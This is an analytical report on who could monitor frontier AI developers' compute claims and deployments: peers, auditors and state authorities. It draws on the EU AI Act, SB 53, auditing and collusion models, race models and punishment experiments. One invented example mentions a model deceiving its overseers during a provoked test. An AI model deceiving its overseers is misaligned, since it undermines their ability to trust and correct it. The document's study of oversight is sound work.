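# Peer, third-party and state monitoring of AI systems and training compute

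## What is monitored, who could monitor it and how to judge them

Developers of large AI models report how much computation they used in training, which safety tests their staff ran and how the systems behaved. Regulators need to know whether these reports are true to determine which legal duties apply, and rival developers want to know whether their own caution will just lose them customers. Most outsiders have little evidence for judging the reports. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders can test against evidence. They named users, regulators, academics and competing developers among those who would want to test such claims.

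The claim "We trained this model with 8 × 10^25 operations" is easier to check than "Our safeguards are robust", which is hard to pin down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim, such as a training compute figure, is true, while evaluation measures or characterises what a system does. The paper reports that outside assessors mostly evaluate, partly because companies have seldom made claims specific enough to verify. The lack of specific claims limits every kind of monitor equally, because none can show that a vague statement is false.

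### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with the size of the model, the amount of training data and the number of passes over that data. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. They would rather regulate by capability itself, which is more closely tied to the danger.

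Compute also has practical advantages over the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. A supplier can refuse to sell chips, but nobody can take back an algorithm once it has spread. A handful of firms dominate chip design, lithography and fabrication. Compute is also a quantity, which the paper describes as easy to measure, report and verify. The claim about verification is more convincing for the chips than for the training run. Even an outsider who knows how many chips a data centre holds does not know which operations went into which model, because the developer keeps those records.

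The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk in the legal sense, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The July 2026 text of *Article 51* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk still uses this figure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the copy of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

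The EU AI Act and SB 53 count training compute slightly differently. A recital of the EU Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, counts all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not name synthetic data. A developer could therefore honestly arrive at two different totals for the same model, so a gap between them does not by itself show that the developer lied. SB 53 also covers developers that have only begun training but intend to pass the threshold, so a monitor sometimes has to assess their plans.

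Critics say that compute thresholds become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how pre-training, the stage on which early rules focused, has become less important relative to reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. Fewer models pass the Californian threshold for now. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, put the number of models above 10^26 at a handful and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. An authority can still use a compute threshold to decide where to look, though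 not to establish what it will find. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer could verify who falls under them.

### Public and internal deployment

The other thing to monitor is what a developer does with a model once it works. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model or build it into other software, but giving the model to an outside tester does not count. Public deployment in this sense produces evidence outside the company, because customers complain, researchers probe the product, journalists write about it and competitors subscribe to analyze it.

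Internal deployment leaves almost no traces that outsiders can observe. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available for use exclusively inside the organization that developed it. The model is past the experimental stage and doing real work. It often differs from the public version. Companies use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and they may let a system read proprietary code, write experimental code or launch training runs. Staff can change its instructions directly. Because the company has no release date by which it must freeze a version, the model may also change from week to week, and an inspection can be out of date within a month.

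This gap is likely to matter more over time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) forecasts that developers will first use their most advanced future systems internally, and that competition may push them to release less to the public. If so, outsiders will see the systems that most need checking later than any others.

The law has begun to cover companies' internal use of AI, but only to a limited extent. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. Kwon and Casper object that the Office receives summaries without the underlying test data, and that SB 53 does not define "extensive" internal use. They also describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to know where to look, but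 only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

### Who could do the monitoring

A peer monitor is a developer that checks another developer, or a state that checks a rival state. A third-party auditor, or independent evaluator, is a non-governmental organisation that checks a developer's claims or systems and is not itself a developer. It sometimes uses embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. A state authority is a government body with a legal or official role in checking developers. In central monitoring, one body has authority over all the monitored parties, as a national regulator or an international agency might.

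The labels say less than one would hope about how a monitor will behave. Four questions say more.

| | Peer monitor | Third-party auditor | State authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Nobody, or rivals by agreement | Usually the developer, by contract; sometimes because a law requires an audit | The legislature or government |
| Who pays it? | It bears its own costs | Developers, philanthropists, or both | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees |
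| What may it see? | Public products and papers, plus whatever an agreement opens | Non-public material, within the contract or the law | What the law compels and what developers volunteer |
| Who receives its findings? | Its own management first, then anyone it chooses to tell | The developer, and often the public or a regulator in shortened form | The authority itself, other officials, and the public in part |

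Money and access put the most pressure on auditors. Brundage and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers mostly take part in evaluations voluntarily and keep substantial leverage over the terms. An evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. When auditors compete for contracts from the companies they audit, the paper warns of "rubber stamping" like that seen in financial auditing before 2008. It suggests that insurers or a pool administered by a regulator could pay auditors instead, but acknowledges that there is little evidence on such alternatives.

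The difficult question for a state authority is how much access to company information it should have. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI, but explicitly opposed giving them more corporate information than an ordinary customer could get. (Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI developer.) Customer-level access would work reasonably well for public products, but it would show a government nothing about internal deployment, where there are no ordinary customers. SB 53's confidential summaries already go beyond that level of access.

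Real arrangements mix the types. California has passed a law under which the state will certify independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models, by January 2028. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report and submit them to a state agency and the Attorney General, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. Combining the two laws would produce a state-licensed private auditor paid by the company it checks. It would still be a third-party auditor, because a private organisation does the checking, but its independence would depend on whether it feared losing its licence more than losing the client.

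Companies can also support evaluators without giving them money. The non-profit evaluator METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The work used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to a model), according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website. OpenAI provided the credits free of charge, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This does not show that METR was more lenient as a result, but an account of who funds an evaluator should include such support.

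### How to judge a monitor

One of the three tests used in the comparison is local knowledge, meaning what only people close to the work can know, such as which training runs are unusual or which test results look wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, starts from the premise that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that government bodies should verify what they say. But a rival's engineers, who know what a normal training run looks like, may have no idea what happened in a particular one, and an inspector with legal powers may get the logs and not see what is odd about them. Few people have both the expertise and the information. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised safety evaluators, including those in government institutes, number only a few hundred full-time staff.

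The test of detection is how well a monitor finds misreporting. Misreporting is a false or misleading statement, or an omission, in what a monitored party or a monitor reports. The measure is detection probability, the chance that a monitor finds and reports a violation that has occurred. Finding a violation without reporting it doesn't count, because the public is no better informed. For example, an auditor might notice that a developer left reinforcement learning out of its compute total but keep quiet to protect a contract.

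A monitor can achieve a high detection probability by accusing everyone, so its resistance to undue claims needs a separate test. An undue claim is an accusation, a claim of compliance, or a demand for information or restraint that the facts or the rules do not warrant. For accusations, the measure is the false-positive rate, the chance that a monitor reports a violation by a party that committed none. Suppose developers file 100 compute reports and 10 are false. A monitor with a detection probability of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% catches 8 of the false reports but also accuses 9 of the 90 honest ones. More than half of its accusations are wrong, although either rate looks decent on its own.

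Undue claims about AI could take forms like these (the cases are invented, the legal provisions are real):

- **A rival's false accusation.** SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as developers. An employee of a competing company could report that another developer's model had deceived its overseers, when it had done so only in a test designed to provoke deception, which the law excludes. Officials may pass incident reports on to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government.
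- **An unearned claim of compliance.** A developer announces that it followed its published safety framework before a release, having skipped one of the assessments. SB 53 forbids materially false statements of this kind, with an exception for those made reasonably and in good faith. The claim is misreporting by the developer. Resistance concerns the monitor's part in it, namely whether an auditor puts its name to the claim.
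- **A demand for secrets.** An official who should receive a summary of internal risks asks for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. SB 53 does not require the developer to hand them over, and it lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redaction. Under a federal bill that Kwon and Casper discuss, regulators could request weights, so the same demand would be legitimate there.

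Several kinds of evidence help show how well the monitors do on these tests, each useful for different questions. Formal models show what a self-interested monitor would do under stated rewards and penalties. This exposes bad incentives, but not how strongly real companies respond to them. Experiments can measure a response, though in a setting much simpler than an AI laboratory. Nuclear power, chemicals, finance and aviation offer decades of real monitoring with real money at stake, but it is hard to decide which parts carry over to software that changes every week. The AI incidents of 2026 are the closest evidence and the most skewed, because the record contains only what somebody discovered and disclosed. They can show who found a problem first, but they can't be used to calculate a detection probability, since nobody knows how many problems went unfound. Technical work on compute can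 establish how closely an outsider could check a reported total and what access that would require, although whether a developer or a rival state would grant that access is a political question.

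## What models of incentives predict about each monitor

Most economic models of monitoring rest on one inequality. A company that cares only about expected money will not break a rule when

*detection probability × penalty > gain from the violation*

Suppose a developer could gain $200 million by leaving reinforcement learning out of its compute report, which would keep the model under a legal threshold. If the penalty is $1 billion, the violation stops paying once the probability of detection passes 0.2, because the expected penalty then exceeds the gain. A monitor that catches one such violation in four is therefore good enough. The required probability falls to about 0.17 if the authority also takes back the $200 million whenever it catches the developer.

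Deterrence depends as much on the penalty as on the monitor. If the law capped the penalty at $100 million, even certain detection would not deter the developer, because it would still come out $100 million ahead. Deterrence also depends on how likely the developer's managers think detection is, and they may badly misjudge how good the monitor is.

False accusations weaken deterrence as well as harming the accused. If an accusation alone brings the penalty, an honest developer risks it too, so honesty is the better choice only when the difference between the detection probability and the false-positive rate, times the penalty, exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of violators but also accuses 70% of honest developers, and the penalty is $1 billion. Cheating then adds only $100 million to the expected penalty, so a developer that gains $200 million by cheating still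 profits.

Rivals and auditors can detect violations, but the heavy penalties in this inequality mostly come from the state. A rival that discovers a violation can publicise it or refuse to cooperate with the violator, but it can't impose a fine.

### Why peers may monitor well

The classic argument for peer monitoring comes from village lending. Banks in poor rural areas could not tell what farmers did with their loans, but the farmers' neighbours could see this without effort. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, modelled how a lender could use that knowledge. Each borrower chooses between a safe project and a risky one that pays more if it succeeds but fails more often. The lender can't see the borrower's choice and loses money if the project fails. Larger loans make the risky project more tempting, so the lender keeps loans small. Stiglitz then adds a neighbour who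 cosigns the loan. If the borrower defaults, the neighbour pays part of the debt, provided he is solvent himself.

Cosigning makes both neighbours' incomes riskier, and a bank could bear that risk more easily than they can. In return, they get larger loans and a lower interest rate. Stiglitz proves that the borrowers are better off when the cosigner's share is small, but does not establish what happens when it is large. His example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent to groups of about five people who were jointly responsible for repayment and could not get new loans until they had repaid the old ones. About 2% of its loans defaulted, against 60 to 70% at some other lenders. Monitoring can't be credited with the whole gap, because the groups also chose their own members. Stiglitz expects the safest borrowers to group together, leaving the riskiest to form their own groups. A club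 of careful AI developers that checked each other's work might similarly leave out the developers that most need checking.

The neighbours in this model never report anyone. Stiglitz assumes that they choose a project together and agree to keep quiet if they choose the risky one. If one neighbour informed on the other, the other would have time to do the same in return, so neither gains by breaking the agreement. Cosigning works because the shared loss makes both prefer the safe project. Shared liability might likewise lead AI developers to restrain one another without reporting anything to a regulator.

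Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, considered how a lender could manage with very few checks of its own. In his model, a bad project turns a loan of 1 into nothing and a good project turns it into a larger amount. Suppose that amount is 1.5 and an interview to tell good from bad costs 2. The lender would lose money by interviewing applicants one at a time, since each good loan earns only 0.5. But it can make five people apply together, interview one at random, and lend to all or none of them based on the result. Five good loans earn 2.5, which covers the interview.

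The scheme relies on the applicants to keep bad risks out of the group, but a bad risk can use his loan to bribe his way in. Varian shows that the good applicants turn the bribe down only if their own projects return more than 2. If the lender pays out the loans one after another, so that later members depend on earlier ones, a smaller return is enough, about 1.29 for five good applicants. An authority with few inspectors could try something similar with AI developers, for example by giving a group a valuable joint licence and withdrawing it from every member if one failed a spot check. The developers would keep careless applicants out only if the licence was worth more to them than whatever those applicants could offer.

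Varian also shows that the principal, the party that wants the rule kept, gains more from a monitor who makes the desired action a dollar cheaper for the agent than from one who makes the undesired action a dollar more expensive. Both steer the agent towards the desired action, but the first also makes the agent more willing to take part. For AI, this favours peers who share test methods and help each other fix problems over peers who only threaten exposure, especially where developers can refuse to join. But developers can also help one another in ways that weaken the rules. Varian shows that the principal is worse off when agents insure each other against outcomes the principal can already see. An industry fund that paid its members' fines would have that effect.

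Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) uses case studies of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems managed by their users to identify features that the lasting ones shared. One is that the monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. A guard whom the farmers can dismiss has a reason to turn up for work and not to harass people. This principle carries over less easily to AI because the victims are different. When a farmer takes too much water, the other farmers, who control the guard, go short, whereas much of the harm from a reckless AI developer would fall on people outside the industry. A monitor who answered only to developers would have much the same incentives as an auditor who depends on the client's goodwill.

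### Free-riding and rivalry

Stiglitz expected peer monitoring to fail in large groups. Each member would rather let someone else do the work and face the resentment for reporting an offender, and each member's share of the loss shrinks as the group grows. Suppose that checking one AI developer costs $3 million and would spare the industry's ten companies $10 million in expected losses from an accident and the backlash after it. If they share that loss equally, each would save only $1 million, so none would pay for the check. A company that bears 40% of the loss would save $4 million, so it would pay. Frontier AI has few large developers, so free-riding is probably a smaller problem there than in a large group such as a big village.

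Rivalry is a bigger one. A Grameen borrower loses money when her neighbour defaults, but an AI developer may gain customers when a rival has to pay a fine or delay a release. The developer therefore has a good reason to look hard for violations, but also to allege them on weak evidence. The deterrence condition applies to the accuser too. If a false accusation would win $50 million in business and there is a 10% chance that anyone proves it unfounded, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter it, and an embarrassing correction is unlikely to cost that much.

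A rival may also keep quiet about misconduct for fear of being accused in return. This threat keeps Stiglitz's neighbours silent, and it would do the same to two developers that both trained on data they had no right to use or both skipped the same test. Together, these incentives predict that rivals will loudly accuse each other of things only the accused does, but will rarely object to practices the whole industry shares, which may well be more dangerous.

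### Collusion between the auditor and the developer

An auditor who knows about a violation could take a bribe to keep quiet. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who rely on auditors' reports about a manager who knows more about the firm than they do. An internal auditor costs the shareholders nothing but may collude with the manager. An external auditor is costly but never colludes. In the model, auditors of either kind are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

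A heavier penalty has a side effect in this model. The manager will pay more to avoid it, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. A developer facing a $1 billion fine would pay its auditor anything up to $1 billion for silence, and doubling the fine doubles that ceiling. Kofman and Lawarrée find that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when the law allows unlimited punishment. Raising the penalty is therefore a poorer substitute for detection than the simple inequality implies. (In AI the bribe would hardly be a suitcase of cash. It could be next year's contract, or early access to the next model.)

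The optimal contract in the model may call for random external audits, which can deter violations for less money than auditing every developer. In a hypothetical example, an external audit costs $20 million and finds any violation there is. Auditing all ten developers costs $200 million, while auditing three chosen at random costs $60 million. If the penalty is $1 billion, a 30% chance of being audited gives a violator an expected penalty of $300 million, which still exceeds the $200 million gain from the violation. The internal auditors continue as before, and reports from the honest ones add no cost.

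Kofman and Lawarrée distinguish the two auditors by cost and willingness to collude. In AI they would probably also differ in knowledge, because an outsider may not know which logs to ask for. If the external auditor misses half of all violations, auditing three times in ten gives a detection probability of only 0.15, and the authority has to pay for five in ten to get back above 0.2. Using both auditors makes sense when the external one is expensive but reasonably well informed and the internal one is honest often enough for its reports to be useful. The internal auditor adds little if the external one is cheap and sees everything, while a corrupt internal auditor runs little risk of being caught if the external one sees almost nothing.

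All this assumes that the authority will carry out the audits it has announced. If it expects every developer to comply, it is tempted to skip the audits to save money, and developers can anticipate this. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) studied a principal that cannot commit to auditing in advance. They conclude that an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, and that even very stiff sanctions for fraud do not make such an auditor worth hiring. In their model, this creates a demand for independent external audits.

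For cases where no incorruptible auditor exists, *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) proposes sending two corruptible supervisors at once and giving each a reason to expose the other. Suppose the developer has $200 million to protect, so it can offer each supervisor at most $100 million to lie. The authority promises $120 million to a supervisor who tells the truth while the other lies, and imposes a punishment worth $120 million on the liar. A supervisor who expects the other to lie earns more by telling the truth ($120 million against $100 million). One who expects the other to tell the truth would lose $20 million by lying, because the punishment exceeds the $100 million bribe. Both therefore report truthfully, and the authority never pays the reward.

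Kofman and Lawarrée argue that something so effective is rare mainly because it means paying two people for one job. To save money, the authority could send the second supervisor only some of the time. This works if the authority sometimes tells the second supervisor that he is second, and the developer doesn't know whether it has. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can earn the reward by exposing him, so he asks more for his silence than the developer can profitably pay. The scheme fails if the supervisors always know who came first, or never know.

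The mechanism also works only if supervisors do not talk to each other, and Kofman and Lawarrée note that collusion becomes more likely when the game is repeated. It therefore suits AI evaluation poorly, because the field's few hundred specialists meet regularly and the same organisations test the same companies' models year after year. A government could bring in auditors from other fields to make collusion harder, but they would know less about AI.

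Preventing all collusion may not be worth the cost. An authority usually can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so it has to pay any reward for refusing bribes to both. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) weighs that cost against the deterrence lost when dishonest auditors take bribes.

How often to audit depends on whether evidence can be forged or only concealed. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, found that the frequency of audits makes no difference when the auditor and the audited party can conceal evidence but cannot forge it. If they can forge it, the principal gains from both more frequent and more accurate audits. For training compute, authorities should therefore find out whether a developer can produce convincing fake logs or only withhold real ones before they pay for quarterly inspections.

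These models are much less useful for analysing false accusations. Kofman and Lawarrée say a supervisor can fail the principal by shirking, by colluding, or by framing an innocent agent and blackmailing him. They remark that economists seemed not to have studied framing, and they exclude it from their own model by assuming that evidence can't be manipulated without the agent's help. That assumption doesn't fit a rival developer, which can publicly accuse another developer without its help.

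### How often an accusation is right

Suppose one of ten developers has broken a rule. An independent auditor with the same error rates as before, a detection probability of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, is right in 47% of its accusations. Now suppose the monitor is a rival developer that catches violators just as often, but whose interest in the outcome raises its false-positive rate to 0.3. On average it makes 2.7 false accusations (0.3 × 9 compliant developers) and 0.8 correct ones, so it is right 23% of the time.

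One remedy is to act on the rival's accusation only if the auditor confirms it. If the rival's and auditor's errors are independent, both accuse the violator with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both accuse a given honest developer with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The share of confirmed accusations that are correct is then 70%, higher than for the rival's accusations alone.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a rival and an auditor may make the same mistake after reading the same leaked memo or running the same flawed benchmark. In the table's half-overlap row, the joint rates lie midway between those for independence and those for the greatest possible overlap.

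| Who must accuse | Detection probability | False-positive rate | Expected false accusations | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Rival alone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.70 | 23% |
| Both, independent errors | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 70% |
| Both, errors half overlapping | 0.72 | 0.065 | 0.59 | 55% |
| Both, errors fully overlapping | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 47% |
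| Both, only the false accusations overlapping | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 42% |

When the two monitors' errors overlap fully, confirmation adds nothing, because the rival accuses everyone the auditor accuses. In the last row, the monitors find real violations in different ways but are misled by the same evidence about honest companies, and the result is worse than using the auditor alone. An auditor checking a rival's claim should therefore collect its own evidence, ideally without knowing what the rival found.

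An auditor's errors can also be correlated across the companies it checks. For example, a faulty method of estimating compute will misjudge every developer in the same direction. Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv, in *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations*, show that when one monitor's signals about different agents are positively correlated, a firm does better to spread the agents over several monitors. This is a reason not to let one evaluator, however good, check the whole industry.

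Requiring both monitors to agree means that more violations are missed, because the probability of detection is 0.64 rather than the auditor's 0.8. With a $1 billion penalty, that is still more than enough to deter a $200 million violation. With a $300 million penalty, the auditor alone would deter it, because the expected penalty is $240 million (0.8 × $300 million), but requiring both to agree would not, because 0.64 × $300 million is only $192 million.

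The percentages also depend heavily on how common violations are. If five of the ten developers were violators, 73% of the rival's accusations would be correct with the same error rates. If only one developer in a hundred was a violator, even the auditor would be right in only about 7% of its accusations. Successful deterrence therefore makes a monitor look worse, because a smaller share of its accusations are true when there are fewer violators. With one violator among the ten, the rival's accusation raises the chance that the accused developer is the violator from 10% to 23%, which is a decent reason to open an investigation but a terrible reason to impose a fine.

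### Models of racing AI developers

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a model of an AI race that The-Anh Han and co-authors have used to study monitoring. Developers need a certain number of rounds of work to dominate a field, and in each round they either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Ignoring them is faster but risks a disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, and the researchers calculate which behaviour prevails in the long run.

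The problem arises in the model's "dilemma zone", where society would be better off if all developers were careful but competition makes them reckless. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and there is no monitoring, the zone runs from a disaster risk of about 33%, above which caution is better for society, to about 78%, above which developers settle on caution themselves.

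*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds punishments and rewards to a race of this kind. Punishment slows unsafe developers under some conditions, but under others it amounts to over-regulation and reduces innovation. Rewards do not have that drawback in the latter conditions. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly how dangerous the technology is to choose between them, and it is least likely to know this early on, when the choice matters most.

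*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the monitor's own incentives in a regulatory market, where companies must hire a private, government-licensed regulator. A regulator either invests in good detection methods, at a cost of 1, or doesn't invest and detects nothing. In the main scenario, a regulator that invests catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6, and that company must then slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see whether their regulator has invested before they decide how to behave.

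The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty pays them only for catching unsafe companies. Under what the paper calls vigilant incentives, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. The table shows a regulator's net earnings, calculated from the paper's formulas with a payment of 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, investing regulator | Bounty, idle regulator | Vigilant, investing regulator | Vigilant, idle regulator |
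|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when the regulator has invested | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row is the one that matters in the dilemma zone, because the threat of detection changes what companies do there. Under the bounty, a regulator that invests in good detection deters its companies from violations, so it finds none and earns nothing. Regulators then stop investing, and companies start committing violations again. A bigger bounty would not help, since a regulator cannot collect it from companies that comply. Under vigilant incentives, a regulator keeps its payment if it invests in good detection and loses it otherwise. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good detection, which is 1 here.

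Vigilant pay works imperfectly even in the model. Once companies are reliably safe, a regulator that invests earns 0.20 and an idle one earns 1.20, so some stop investing and unsafe behaviour returns. Investing also loses money if companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage, because regulators then stop investing where they cannot deter anyone. They also found that a detection probability of about 0.6 brought companies' behaviour closest to what society would want. A lower probability requires a harsher penalty, while at a much higher one the market also discourages risks that society would rather companies took.

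That last finding depends on how the model counts harm. In the basic version, a disaster deprives the developer of its prize and hurts nobody else. In an illustrative case for large language models, with an average disaster risk of 50% and a fourfold speed advantage, Bova and colleagues conclude that regulatory markets would mainly bring over-regulation. On these payoffs, society does better by accepting that risk in exchange for speed. When they add harm to outsiders worth 20% of the benefit of having the technology sooner, regulatory markets do significantly better, and with large enough harms over-regulation stops being an important concern. If AI accidents could kill people outside the company, the basic version is therefore weak evidence that too much detection would be harmful.

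Bova and colleagues also compared their market with direct government regulation. A government regulator with the same detection probability did better inside the dilemma zone, where it deterred every company, but caused far more over-regulation outside it. Both results follow from the assumption that the government always invests fully. By contrast, Stiglitz assumed that officials at state lenders have little incentive to monitor loans, though he granted that governments may be able to enforce contracts where private lenders cannot. If government regulators also put little effort into monitoring, their advantage inside the dilemma zone shrinks, and they may over-regulate less outside it.

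Developers in this model never face false accusations, because regulators only catch companies that are unsafe. Over-regulation in the model means slowing down a company whose risk-taking society would prefer to allow. Vigilant pay, taken literally, would penalize a regulator for missing a violation but not for inventing one. A cautious regulator could protect its income by flagging every company, so a real scheme would also need to cut pay for false alarms. Bova and colleagues do discuss invented violations, but as a danger of bounties, which tempt regulators to fake or exaggerate findings when companies are behaving well. They warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if regulators win future work by exposing companies.

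Under vigilant incentives, the government can take money back from a regulator only if it learns what the regulator missed, so it needs some capacity to monitor AI companies itself. The model assumes the government has this capacity and leaves out collusion, although Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company racing for a large prize could offer a regulator more money than the government does. They argue that many private regulators would be harder to corrupt than one public body. The collusion models give some support to this argument, provided that the regulators check one another's work rather than just dividing the companies among themselves.

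Developers could also police each other by agreement. Bova and colleagues describe a 2022 model by Han and co-authors in which companies voluntarily commit to safety norms, and either the other companies or an institution punishes those that break their commitments. In the model, such commitments raised compliance without the risk of over-regulation. They would be more credible alongside a regulatory market, which would detect more of the companies that cheat. But companies that sign to protect their own winnings have no reason to cover harm to outsiders, so Bova and colleagues would keep government targets wherever that harm is large.

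## Experiments on peer, independent and central monitoring

The models make assumptions about how much a monitor knows, how hard it works and what would tempt it to lie. Experiments have measured some of these things with real money at stake, but never with AI developers. The monitors were students, farmers, neighbours, pollution auditors and government inspectors, so the results apply to AI only where the situations are similar.

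### Peers who can punish

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter studied how people use the power to punish one another. They ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities around the world. Four players each received 20 tokens, which they could keep or contribute to a common pot. Each token in the pot earned every player 0.4 tokens, so the group gained 1.6 tokens but the contributor got only 0.4 back. In one version, the players then saw each other's contributions and could punish one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from the punished player.

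Students punished free-riders, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This "antisocial punishment" was rare in Boston, but in a few places high contributors were punished about as much as low ones. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens in Boston to about 6 in Athens, and in some cities antisocial punishment cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. It was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, though a correlation across 16 places doesn't establish the cause.

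The players saw exactly what everyone had paid in, so nobody in this game punished by mistake. Revenge is a plausible motive for punishing, since the groups stayed together and a player who lost tokens in one round could retaliate in the next. The stakes were small and the players were anonymous, whereas large AI developers know who accused them, which could make them more careful or more vindictive.

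In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (2012), Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner added errors to the record of players' contributions. Groups of three played a similar game for 50 rounds, and each player contributed either everything or nothing. Some groups saw accurate records. In others, each contribution had a 10% chance of showing up as a refusal to contribute, while free-riding was always recorded correctly. This gave the record a detection probability of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. Even if all three players contributed every time, it would wrongly show at least one free-rider in 27% of rounds (1 − 0.9³).

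When the records were accurate, groups earned more if harsher punishment was available. When the records contained errors, groups earned less with the standard punishment than with none, even in the long run. With severe punishment they earned about as much as with none, because the gains from extra cooperation only covered the cost of punishing.

Ambrus and Greiner found a partial remedy in a later experiment, *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (2019). When players could punish someone only by majority vote, they cooperated more and earned more, with or without errors in the records. The vote helped mainly by curbing antisocial punishment. AI developers could similarly act on an accusation only if most of them found it convincing. Unlike the players in the game, though, developers have a competitive motive to harm the market leader, and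 a majority might agree to do so.

Another option is to give one person the power to punish. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tried this with 1,543 farmers from 50 communities in Uganda, in *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011). A monitor could punish group members for contributing too little. Some groups elected their monitor, and a lottery picked the monitor in others. Contributions rose when a monitor had the power to punish, and were higher under elected monitors than under those picked by lottery, although both had the same powers.

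Baldassarri and Grossman attribute the difference to legitimacy, which fits Ostrom's point about guards who answer to the farmers. In their experiment, as in her irrigation systems, the people affected chose the monitor. That would not be true if AI developers elected theirs.

### What neighbours know and how to make them say it

In the laboratory the experimenter hands players the facts. Outside it, a peer monitor is useful only if it knows something that others don't and is willing to report it. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested both conditions. The problem they studied is a lender's or a charity's: some very small businesses would grow fast if they had more money, but outsiders can't tell which. The experiment covered 1,345 households in nine neighbourhoods on the edge of Amravati, a city in the Indian state of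 Maharashtra, according to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*. (J-PAL is a research centre that runs and collects randomised trials.)

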